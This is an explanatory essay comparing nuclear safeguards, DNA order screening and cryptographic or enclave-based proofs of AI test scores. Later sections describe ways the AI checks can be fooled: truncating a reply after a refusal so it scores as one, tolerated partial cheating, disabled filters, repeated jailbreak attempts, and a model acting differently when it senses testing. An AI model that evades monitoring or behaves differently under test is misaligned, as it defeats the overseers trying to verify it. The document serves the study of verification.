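| Make enrichment equipment in workshops that held no nuclear material | States report the manufacture of listed equipment |
| Import specialised equipment without the agency's knowledge | States report exports of listed equipment |
| Build a plant and declare it only 180 days before nuclear material arrived | States report designs much earlier (since 1992) |

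Inspectors also gained environmental sampling, in which they swab surfaces and a laboratory analyses single particles for traces of nuclear work. At Tarmiya, swabs had found traces that didn't fit Iraq's cover story. The Board accepted this method in 1995 for places that inspectors could already visit, and the protocol extended it to others. The agency now buys satellite images too. In 2025 it acquired more than 2,800 images, collected nearly 1,000 samples and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

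Under the protocol, the agency needs a question or an inconsistency to justify a visit away from declared sites. The veteran interviewed by PNNL considers it misleading to call this "anytime, anywhere" access, as journalists sometimes do. States bargained over how far they could manage inspectors' access and how the agency would protect what it learned. The equipment lists leave out items that also have non-nuclear uses, and nobody systematically verifies the export reports. States can also refuse the protocol, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the most worrying states can therefore avoid the most intrusive inspections.

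### Judging a whole country

The agency now evaluates each state as a whole, roughly once a year. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how analysts compare the state's reports, the information inspectors collect and other sources, such as news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Software gathers new publications twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each one. Analysts also work out the technically feasible routes the state could take to get material for a bomb, through declared or secret plants, and inspectors look for signs of these routes.

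If the accounts balance and the wider search finds no sign of undeclared work, the IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion" that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". It first drew this conclusion for two states, in its report for 1999. For other states, it may conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful activities. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) counts 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 that have accepted the protocol but are still being evaluated. A state that doesn't get the broader conclusion hasn't necessarily failed. Ukraine didn't get it because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from some of its declared material, although they found nothing that pointed to a weapons programme.

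Russia has been the most persistent critic of this approach. In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Berdennikov (2014) praised the old criteria because they applied equally to every plant of a given type, whatever the country's politics. He warned that tailoring inspections to each state invites political bias. He objected that some of the factors the agency considers are subjective, such as how well a state cooperates and the agency's own experience there. He also wanted the agency to disclose the origin of outside information and defend it in open debate. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) reported that other governments asked which states would be subject to the new approach. The Permanent Mission of the Russian Federation to the United Nations still maintains that the approach is "merely an experiment" until the Board has considered a full report.

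The worry about outside information is reasonable. In Gevorgyan's *IAEA safeguards under pressure* (2026), the nuclear policy expert Tariq Rauf says that the agency can't independently verify intelligence and needs further evidence before it acts. But equal treatment has a drawback too, because a state that cheats can plan around a fixed schedule, as Iraq could between April and November. The agency still has to conclude that nobody has diverted declared material before it can draw the broader conclusion, so judgment supplements the count.

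Neither works without access. After Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed plants and stopped providing updated reports on its nuclear material. The agency said it "could not verify" the status of the plants or the material in them. In September 2026, its Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, and Russia and China objected that this risked politicising a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

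Baker found no known major failure of the system in states that have accepted the protocol, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared plants. This supports wider access, but it isn't conclusive, because states with something to hide have good reason not to accept the protocol, and any programmes that inspectors never found can't be counted.

### Copying the toolkit for AI

Several proposals for governing AI borrow from the IAEA. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it a vital role model for controlling the computing power behind AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on the distinction between correct and complete declarations in its framework.

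Krawec looks for AI versions of 24 of the agency's tools and discusses three in detail. She rates the feasibility of a database of public information about AI as high, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reports by developers as medium, and lists of the hardware in each data centre as low, because the lists would require an international body with the power to demand them.

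These ratings concern how easy a tool is to introduce, not how likely it is to catch a cheat. A public database might well be useful, since Iraq left clues in open publications, but voluntary reports contain only what developers choose to disclose. The hardware list resembles the old material accounting. It could confirm that the declared chips are in place, but not that the company has no others, and it wouldn't show what the models trained on them can do. Krawec's more useful lesson is that inspectors should compare independent kinds of information, so that a false statement would have to pass several checks.

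The comparison is weakest for physical evidence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* makes much the same objection as Fujimoto and Benz, that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements nuclear inspectors rely on. The particles at Tarmiya contradicted Iraq's story whether or not Iraq cooperated. A dangerous ability in an AI model leaves no physical residue, and the nearest substitutes, such as logs and training records, are files the developer controls. Chips are easier to compare with uranium because inspectors can find and count them, and Baker limits his lessons for AI to training that uses large numbers of specialised chips.

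### The five conditions on and off the list

Material accounting meets most of the five conditions for a pass/fail check. Inspectors know beforehand what quantity to look for and can compare it with the state's records. Seals help ensure that they measure the right material, and plutonium weighs the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. If the accounts balance, inspectors can rely on that result until the next inspection. A shortfall calls for an investigation.

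The search for undeclared nuclear work doesn't fully meet any of the conditions for pass/fail verification. Nobody can list every form that a secret programme might take, and no country is known to be free of one and so able to serve as a reference. Inspectors may search the wrong building. The state may also change its behaviour because they are there, as Iraq did when it moved incriminating documents to keep them from inspectors. And if the agency reported only that a country had failed, the Board wouldn't know whether to ask for an explanation, demand a visit or go to the Security Council.

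## Screening DNA orders against a list of dangerous sequences

Nuclear inspectors have to worry about material that a state never shows them. A company that makes DNA to order has an advantage, because it can't make anything until the customer sends the full sequence. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. Laboratories order stretches of it for purposes such as vaccine and cancer treatment research. The company can read every letter of the sequence, but it still has to decide whether the product would be dangerous and whether this customer should have it.

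In 2002, scientists built infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA at a cost of more than $10 per nucleotide. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, and the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026, *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*). In the mid-2000s, private groups began developing screening software for companies to use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen their orders, estimates its share of the world's synthetic DNA at about 80%, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) describes the true share of screened DNA as unknown.

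### From the order to the verdict

A typical check has four steps:

1. Software cuts the order into short, overlapping windows. With windows of 42 letters, the first covers letters 1 to 42, the second covers 2 to 43, and so on, so a gene of 1,000 letters gives 959 windows. The software also translates the DNA into the protein it would produce, because different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein.
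2. It compares the windows with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or protein associated with dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. If nothing matches, the company makes the DNA.
4. If something matches, a specialist looks at the match and checks the customer.

Most tools look for close resemblance rather than an exact match. They compare an order with both listed and harmless sequences to estimate which it is closer to. This leaves many ambiguous cases for specialists. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a study of BLAST, the standard program for finding similar sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly pointed to a pathogen or toxin of concern.

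SecureDNA, a free system from a Swiss non-profit foundation, looks for exact matches instead. Its developers cut each listed sequence into windows and, for some of these windows, add variants that they predict would still work. They then delete every window that also occurs in unregulated DNA. If β is the set of listed windows, β′ the set of variants and α the set of windows from harmless DNA, the final list is

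(β ∪ β′) ∖ α,

which means everything in β or β′ that isn't in α. The comparison itself then requires no judgment, because a window is either on the list or not.

### Hiding the order and the list from each other

An order may contain a trade secret, such as the design of a new drug, so customers don't want to send it to an outside screener. The people who keep the list may have secrets too. If scientists discover that an obscure virus could cause a pandemic, adding it to a public list would advertise the danger.

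Both sides could convert their windows into codes with a hash and compare the codes. A hash always turns the same input into the same code and is hard to reverse. But DNA windows are so short that someone could hash huge numbers of likely ones, build a dictionary and look up the codes. Adding a secret key prevents this only if neither the DNA company nor the database operator has the key.

SecureDNA therefore gives the key to a third party, the key server, which limits how many windows anyone can process. The key server has to apply the key without seeing the window. To illustrate with ordinary numbers, suppose the window is represented by 3 and the key is 2. The company picks a random number, say 5, and sends the key server 3⁵, or 243. The key server squares this and returns 59,049. The company takes the fifth root and gets 9, which is 3². It now has the window scrambled with the key, although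 it never received the key and the key server never received the 3. Anyone could work backwards with numbers this small, but the real system uses points on an elliptic curve, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from those.

The company sends the scrambled window to the database operator, who holds only a scrambled version of the list and checks whether the window is in it.

Anyone who stole the key could unscramble both the orders and the list, so the developers split it among five servers, any three of which can do the calculation together. The key is like the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each server holds one other point on the curve. It takes three points to determine the parabola, because infinitely many parabolas pass through two. The servers never reassemble the key, and they replace their shares every week or two.

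The privacy isn't perfect, because the database operator learns the length of the order and possibly whether parts of it recur in other orders. If there is a match, the operator also learns which listed entry it involves. This is more than an inspector learns from an honest host in the neutron protocol for warheads, but far less than the full sequence.

The two systems also guard against different people. A warhead inspector suspects the host, who owns the object and prepares the detectors. SecureDNA is designed on the assumption that the DNA company wants to catch dangerous orders and that the danger comes from customers. After each check, the company gets a signed, dated receipt that records the number of windows screened and the version of the list, which it can later use to show that it did its duty. The receipt can't prove that the company made only the DNA it had screened. For benchtop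 synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, Baum and colleagues want hardware that can't start until it receives a valid result.

Someone also has to check the screening system itself. An outside study, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), found structural weaknesses in the protocols that connect the system's parts.

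### Thirty false alarms in 150,000 orders

Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made for customers. Together, these sequences contained 67 million nucleotides.

| Result | Share of sequences |
|---|---|
| No match | 96% |
| A match that also occurs in harmless DNA or in common laboratory tools, so no alert | About 3% |
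| Alert, but no recommendation to refuse | 0.57% |
| Recommendation to refuse unless the customer has permission | 0.27% |

Thirty of the recommended refusals were false alarms, about 1 in 5,000 sequences. All thirty came from relatives of controlled viruses or from deliberately made mutants, none of which were in GenBank, the public library of DNA sequences.

The system raised no false alarms for sequences in GenBank and missed none of the controlled sequences in the test. These results are less impressive than they sound because the developers had already dealt with false alarms from GenBank by using it to remove harmless windows from the list. They had also built the list from the same official registers of controlled pathogens that supplied the test's dangerous sequences. The test shows that the matching works, but not whether the registers include everything they should.

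The company's software processes about 1,100 nucleotides a second on one processor thread, and the whole check takes less time than most web pages take to load. In one demonstration, a batch of 40 million nucleotides took under ten minutes and cost the customer 61 cents in rented computing. A $50 computer is enough for a benchtop machine. Baum and colleagues say that their current equipment could screen more than 4 trillion nucleotides a year, enough to meet projected world demand through 2029.

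### A match says little about the customer

At current rates of DNA production, Baum and colleagues expect about 50 requests a day worldwide from researchers with a legitimate need for controlled sequences, and about four false alarms. More than nine in ten refusals would therefore involve a sequence that really is controlled, but almost none would involve a customer who meant harm. If one customer a year ordered a controlled sequence to hurt people, all but one of that year's nearly 20,000 refusals (54 × 365) would involve someone with honest intentions.

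A match is therefore a reason to ask questions. EBRC describes the "follow-up screening" that US guidance has recommended since 2010, in which the company contacts the customer to find out whether they are allowed to have the sequence and whether they have a good reason for wanting it. A vaccine laboratory might have good reason to order part of a dangerous influenza strain, but the same order from an unknown buyer with no laboratory would be alarming. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* makes the point that risk depends on who is ordering and why, as well as on what they order. Comparing sequences cannot establish who the customer is or why they want the DNA. ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, from the US health department's preparedness office, also recommends that checks follow the material, by verifying the legitimacy of each recipient of a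 sequence of concern.

These checks take time. Some companies telephone the customer's biosafety office to ask whether a laboratory has permission to work with an organism. SecureDNA tries to automate this with exemption tokens. A laboratory tells its biosafety officer which organisms it wants to work with, and the officer signs a digital certificate for the ones it may use. When a member of the laboratory orders a listed sequence, the system checks that the certificate covers it, lets the order through, and notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact.

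This replaces a telephone call with a certificate, but the officer still had to judge the laboratory beforehand, using knowledge of the people and the project that a DNA company wouldn't have. The arrangement works well if the officer is careful, but the software can't check that.

SecureDNA's output allows for human judgment. It is one of three answers, "accepted", "alert" or "denied". In an earlier version of the paper, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) explain that the answer is only advice for DNA companies, whose staff can look into it, but is final on a benchtop machine.

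### Resemblance is not the same as harm

The software checks whether an order resembles anything on a predefined list. People care about whether the product would hurt anyone, and a check for resemblance can flag harmless orders and miss dangerous ones.

Some listed DNA is harmless. About 0.13% of the sequences in SecureDNA's test matched genes that came from regulated microbes but couldn't make another microbe more dangerous. Another 0.45% matched sequences that originally came from a regulated organism or a human virus but are now everyday tools in biotechnology. The developers decided that the software shouldn't refuse either group. They needed knowledge of biology to decide this, and the software then applied their decision automatically.

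Dangerous DNA may also be missing from the list or look unlike anything on it. AI has made this more pressing because design programs can propose proteins that differ from natural ones but might do the same thing. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues tested how well screening software would handle such proteins. They used AI programs to produce roughly 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

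| Screening tools | Original proteins | AI-redesigned variants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Flagged nearly all | Missed thousands |
| After the update | – | Flagged about 97% |

The team did all this on computers and made none of the proteins, so it isn't clear how many of the variants would work. The 3% is the share of designs that the tools missed. Some of those designs may not work, and missing them lets nothing dangerous through, so the rate of missed weapons could be lower.

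The team then tried a harder test on four updated tools. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) report that two did well without further changes. A third missed too many dangerous sequences and the fourth raised too many false alarms, though other versions from the same providers did better. Scores still varied considerably between tools. Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the updated software is effective against widely used design programs. A separate laboratory experiment with harmless proteins suggested that current AI may not be able to produce a protein that both works and evades the updated tools.

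Wittmann and colleagues expect their screening tools to become less reliable. The tools judge what a protein does by how closely its sequence resembles known dangerous ones, and better design programs will weaken the link between resemblance and function. The obvious alternative is to predict function directly from the sequence. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because working proteins have to obey physical and chemical constraints that a model can learn, and proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case. But Wittmann and colleagues say no such tool is ready for use. For the hardest cases, they think a reliable decision will probably also need information about the customer and about other orders.

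DNA companies, AI researchers and developers of screening tools, who knew much more than a customer or an ordinary user of the software, worked together to study what the tools had missed and update them. They needed a test set that they couldn't publish because it might help someone do harm, so outsiders have to apply to an international biosecurity body for access. The tools' ordinary results would never have revealed the problem, since an order that wrongly passes looks the same as one that rightly passes. A fixed set of questions for testing an AI model has the same weakness, so someone who can study the failures has to keep revising it.

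Secrecy can make that revision harder. In Baum and colleagues' 2024 design, no single person knows the complete list. A scientist could add a newly discovered threat without revealing it to the people who run the servers or to other contributors. This improves security, but if contributors used the system this way, nobody could read the whole list to check for gaps. This was not yet a problem in the 2024 prototype, because every entry was public.

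### Who tests the screeners?

The United States has recently changed its rules. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) lists six duties that a 2024 framework gave suppliers of DNA to federally funded researchers: state publicly, or to the customer and funder, that they follow the framework; screen orders; screen customers who order sequences of concern; report suspicious orders; keep records; and protect their computer systems. The framework relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied.

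On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced it with a national policy that takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. These suppliers must run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and must check their customers. They must keep records for at least eight years, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains.

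NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for deciding what belongs on it. It will also run red-team tests on both screeners and suppliers, with its staff acting as adversaries. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomes these changes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* It notes that researchers who break the rules could lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, but objects that the policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. A future administration could also revise the policy.

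Another problem is that NIST's duties depend on available funding. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper report on the policy, 王 (2026) writes that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said it was uncertain whether the funding would arrive. The report also quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

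Congress is considering broader rules. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers to screen orders. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* reports that the bill would also set up audits and adversarial tests. A second bipartisan bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would direct NIST to develop technical standards. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA companies in calling for mandatory screening.

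NTI wants Congress to have the rules reviewed every two years, but the new policy requires a review only every four. Two years seems better because AI design programs are improving so quickly, and the list itself will need changes much more often than that.

The European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand have also put forward guidance or legislation. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* points out that all of these frameworks, like the American one, still focus on sequences from known pathogens. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that US rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to follow them to sell to American customers. She recommends aligning the rules with the standards of ISO, the international standards organisation, and building on NIST's tests of what screeners can detect.

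Shared tests let people compare screeners. NIST has produced a common dataset, and all the tools in Wittmann and colleagues' follow-up study had detected natural sequences of concern in it. That established a minimum standard, but it didn't predict how well each tool would handle redesigned proteins. The new policy's red-team tests could help predict this if the testers keep inventing new cases.

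In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set 2030 targets for both the software and the people who use it. They want more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want access to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers.

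### The five conditions for matches and for customers

The parties can define a match in advance, but they can't do the same for "harmful" or "has a good reason". They can check an order against a list of dangerous sequences, but nobody has a similar list of legitimate purposes. Countries disagree about which sequences belong on the list, and SecureDNA labels each entry with the regions that regulate it.

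If the company makes exactly what the customer ordered, it can be sure it is screening the right item. An outsider has to trust the company or its hardware to know this. A sequence also stays the same whether or not anyone is screening it. But customers can change what they order and what they say about it, so a company can't assume that a convincing explanation is true.

If nothing in an order matches the list, a "pass" is enough for the company to make the DNA. After a match, the company needs to know which sequence matched, who the customer is and what the laboratory is allowed to do.

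## Proving an AI test score without revealing the model

SecureDNA compares a customer's secret order with a list that can also be secret. A developer could run a secret model on a secret test in a similar way, so that outsiders would learn only the score. This is the closest thing AI has to a warhead check, because the auditor gets a result without seeing the model's design.

To prove a test score without revealing the model, engineers have proposed using mathematical proofs, using sealed computers, and recomputing random samples of a data centre's work. Each method can tie a result to a particular model, but none can show that a model with a good score is safe.

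### Commit, run, prove

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, set out how a developer could prove a score with a zero-knowledge proof:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights. Changing any weight would change the hash, so the developer can't quietly swap the model later.
2. Software rewrites the model as a long list of additions and multiplications.
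3. The developer runs the test in the ordinary way and records the inputs and outputs.
4. For each question, the developer's computer produces a proof that the model behind the hash turns this input into this output.
5. A final proof confirms that all the earlier proofs are valid and adds up the score. The developer publishes it with the score and the hash.

Anyone can check the result without the weights and without repeating the calculation. In simplified form, the developer's software encodes every intermediate value as a polynomial, a formula whose graph is a curve. Changing one value produces a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than one million points. The checker therefore tests the equations these polynomials must satisfy at a random point. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws such points from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so a false calculation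 has almost no chance of passing.

In step 5, the developer could instead publish all the outputs with their proofs. A rival might use the outputs to train a copycat model, but outsiders could also notice problems that the test's designers weren't looking for. South and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system with good overall accuracy that works much better on white and male faces. If the developer proved only the overall accuracy, outsiders couldn't see this difference.

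The score also has to belong to the model that people use. South and colleagues propose that a user who doubts a reply could challenge the developer to prove that it came from the model with the published hash. The developer can answer users immediately and later produce proofs only for the replies that someone challenges.

### From 250,000 parameters to 400 billion

In 2024, these proofs were far too slow for large models. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to prove a single token from a language model with 250,000 parameters. Proofs now cover models more than a million times as large.

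| System | Largest model here | Proving speed | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 tokens a second | Yes |

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the speed in the table is for one Nvidia H100 chip. At that speed, proving 1,000 exchanges of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours. Each proof is about 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving is about 72 to 94 times slower per chip than running the same model normally.

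Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request with Sable at 6.4 cents. Proving every reply to every customer would be expensive at that price, but a test with 1,000 such requests would cost $64. However, Sable's proofs reveal a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model completely, and therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

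Other researchers prove only part of each calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs for sampled layers of models up to Llama-2-70B, although the 70B result comes from one run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model, which took 388 seconds, with a sampling method that takes milliseconds. The faster method gives a weaker guarantee, and each of its proofs contains some of the model's weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives proving times of roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token across published systems.

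### The proved model and the served model

These full proofs work with whole numbers, but AI companies normally run models with rounded decimals. The rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so the same model can give slightly different results on the same input. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the model with a whole-number version and prove what that version does.

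The whole-number version doesn't always behave like the original. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. For FlashProve, Solberg cites disagreement at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. Two other models in Sable scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, but these tests don't measure refusals. If a developer proves a score for the whole-number version but sells the ordinary one, the proven score is for a slightly different model from the one being sold.

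By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard, but Solberg notes that a reply cut short still passes as a shorter reply. If a model writes "I shouldn't help with this" and then helps, a dishonest developer could cut the reply after that sentence and count it as a refusal. Sable prevents this by also proving that the model stopped where it should.

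*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to verify the floating-point calculations a company actually runs when it serves a model. The system records these calculations, picks some at random and checks that each is correct within a rounding tolerance. With the default settings, it is meant to catch a provider that gets at least half the work wrong. If half the blocks of calculation are bad, the chance that 105 random samples miss all of them is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, a provider would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing even once.

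A provider that cheats on 49% of the work is within the tolerance and can pass every time. Song can lower the tolerance to 10%, but this raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and proving takes about 6.6 times as much work. The default may be enough to catch a company that substitutes a cheaper model for a whole reply. It is less suitable for a safety claim, because changing a few tokens can turn a refusal into an answer.

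### Running the test in a sealed computer

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs agreed code on hidden data. The chip takes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. Outsiders can then check which code ran, as they would check a signature on a document. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to run safety tests:

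1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and the code that will mark the answers.
2. The developer and the auditor check the enclave's signed certificate, which shows that it is running the published software.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases one overall result. A certificate ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test, and goes into a public log.
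5. Later, users can send prompts to an enclave that holds the same model. Each reply comes with a certificate that links it to the audited model and its score.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Their enclave had no graphics chip and little memory, so they compressed the weights to 4 bits each. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an ordinary setup with a graphics chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. On a general-knowledge test, the compressed model got 51.4% right, while the uncompressed one got 58.9%. They expect enclaves with graphics chips to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold.

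Running an audit inside a secure hardware enclave is easier to extend to large models than a mathematical proof, but everyone has to trust the hardware's maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers. A false result would then go undetected only if every enclave failed, but a failure in any one of them would expose the weights and the test.

At least one demonstration has involved a leading developer. Harack describes an exchange in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected each other's code and ran it on private data from several organisations. He believes this approach could work at scale today for commercial models, but considers it unwise to assume that current enclaves would protect state secrets from the United States or China.

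Commercial use of enclaves is also growing. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI is testing enclaves that keep customers' prompts private. But he cautions that after a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to see whether anyone would use them, a marketplace for AI models apparently cut off three providers, one of which runs models only in enclaves. He notes that three is a small sample.

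### Recomputing a random sample

Rival states are unlikely to trust each other's chips. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes a system for them that doesn't require a chip both sides trust. Simple devices on a data centre's network cables hash all the traffic. The other country receives the hashes, and the data centre's owner keeps the data. Later, the other country picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to bring the matching data to an isolated set of computers on site. These computers repeat the calculation and release a result in a format both sides agreed on beforehand.

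Random sampling works well against repeated cheating. If 1% of the recorded work broke the rules, 300 random checks would miss all of it only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). The method can't catch work that bypasses the cables, so Cankaya also wants guards, sensors and inspections. When a calculation doesn't match, a government may have cheated or a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit, and someone has to decide which happened.

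One rule in Cankaya's draft would let a data centre run only approved models, and a developer might get approval by passing a standard set of tests. The sampling could then show that the data centre was running the tested model, at least for the recorded work. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests using proofs in a similar way, to check that developers comply with limits on the pace of AI.

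David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, writes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying mainly on checks that computers run only permitted models. Checking what happens in training is harder, but it would let some training continue under agreed limits.

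### What each method proves

| Method | What a valid result shows | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The model behind this hash gave these outputs or this score | The mathematics and the checking software |
| Secure enclave | This code gave this result with this model and this test | The hardware maker and the chip's defences |
| Recomputed samples | The sampled outputs came from the declared model and inputs | The cabling, guards and inspections |

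All three methods can also link the tested model to the one in use, but only for the replies and workloads they cover. This improves on ordinary black-box testing. Pogorelec points out that an outside evaluator otherwise cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one the public gets.

These proofs are less useful for checking the filters, hidden instructions and tools around the model. Song's design commits the provider to its hidden instructions, but the first version doesn't cover separate models that filter requests or replies, and it can't show that what a tool returned is true. A proof could therefore be valid even if the developer had switched off the model's filter.

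The methods also cannot show that the test measures safety. South and colleagues write that a proved score is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

### A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests

Suppose a developer proves that its model refused 980 out of 1,000 harmful requests, and the requests and replies stay sealed. Nobody needs to doubt the number, but it leaves a lot open:

- Which 20 requests did the model answer? Twenty insulting jokes and twenty sets of instructions for making nerve gas would produce the same score.
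- What counted as a refusal? A person or another model had to decide. If another model did the marking, the proof has to cover that model as well, and somebody has to check that it marks sensibly.
- Who wrote the requests, and did the developer train on them?
- What happens if a user keeps trying? If every new wording had an independent 2% chance of success, 35 attempts would succeed at least once 51% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled attacker learns from each failure.
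- Does the model also refuse harmless requests? A model that refused everything would score 100%.
- What could it do if someone stole the weights and trained the refusals away?
- Would it behave the same way if it couldn't tell that it was being tested?
- Is 98% good enough? A service that received a million harmful requests would answer 20,000 of them.

A developer can seal more than one test. A second test could measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, a third could repeat each request in 100 different wordings, and the developer could prove a separate score for chemical weapons. These additions would address several of the questions and make the original score far more informative. But someone has to think of each test first. Auditors often think of the next test only after reading strange answers to the previous one, and they can't read those answers when the test is sealed.

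### Could an auditor explore inside the enclave?

An enclave can run any code that both sides accept, including code that reads activations or fine-tunes the model, so an audit isn't limited to one fixed test. Harack argues that developers could use enclaves to give auditors much deeper access than they do now. The auditor could ask a question, study the result and choose the next question without the weights ever leaving the enclave.

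The auditor needs to see some results to choose the next question, but each result releases information from the enclave. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit. A score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it can reveal just under ten bits. A 400-billion-parameter model with 4 bits per weight contains 1.6 trillion bits, so nobody could copy it with a few thousand such answers.

A trade secret can contain much less information than the model's weights. If a model has between 1 and 128 layers, an auditor could find the exact number with seven yes-or-no questions. Scores can also reveal individual results. Suppose the model refuses 980 out of 1,000 requests, and the auditor removes request 17 and runs the test again. If the score is now 980 out of 999, the model answered request 17. An auditor who can choose many overlapping tests can reconstruct many of the results that the total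 was supposed to hide.

Song points out that a proof system for a whole-number version of the model sometimes fails because the served model gave a different reply. Whether it fails depends on hidden values inside the model, so someone who sent enough requests could learn about those values from the failures.

The developer could inspect every piece of code before the enclave runs it and reject anything that would reveal trade secrets. But then the developer would see the auditor's questions, which the auditor may have good reason to keep secret. Alternatively, the two sides could keep the questions secret and restrict the answers to a fixed format. That protects both of them, but a fixed format can't convey an unexpected discovery.

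Cankaya's design goes further and removes manual inspection where possible, to protect secrets and to check millions of workloads a day. This suits a treaty with clear rules, but it would be a poor way to investigate a strange model.

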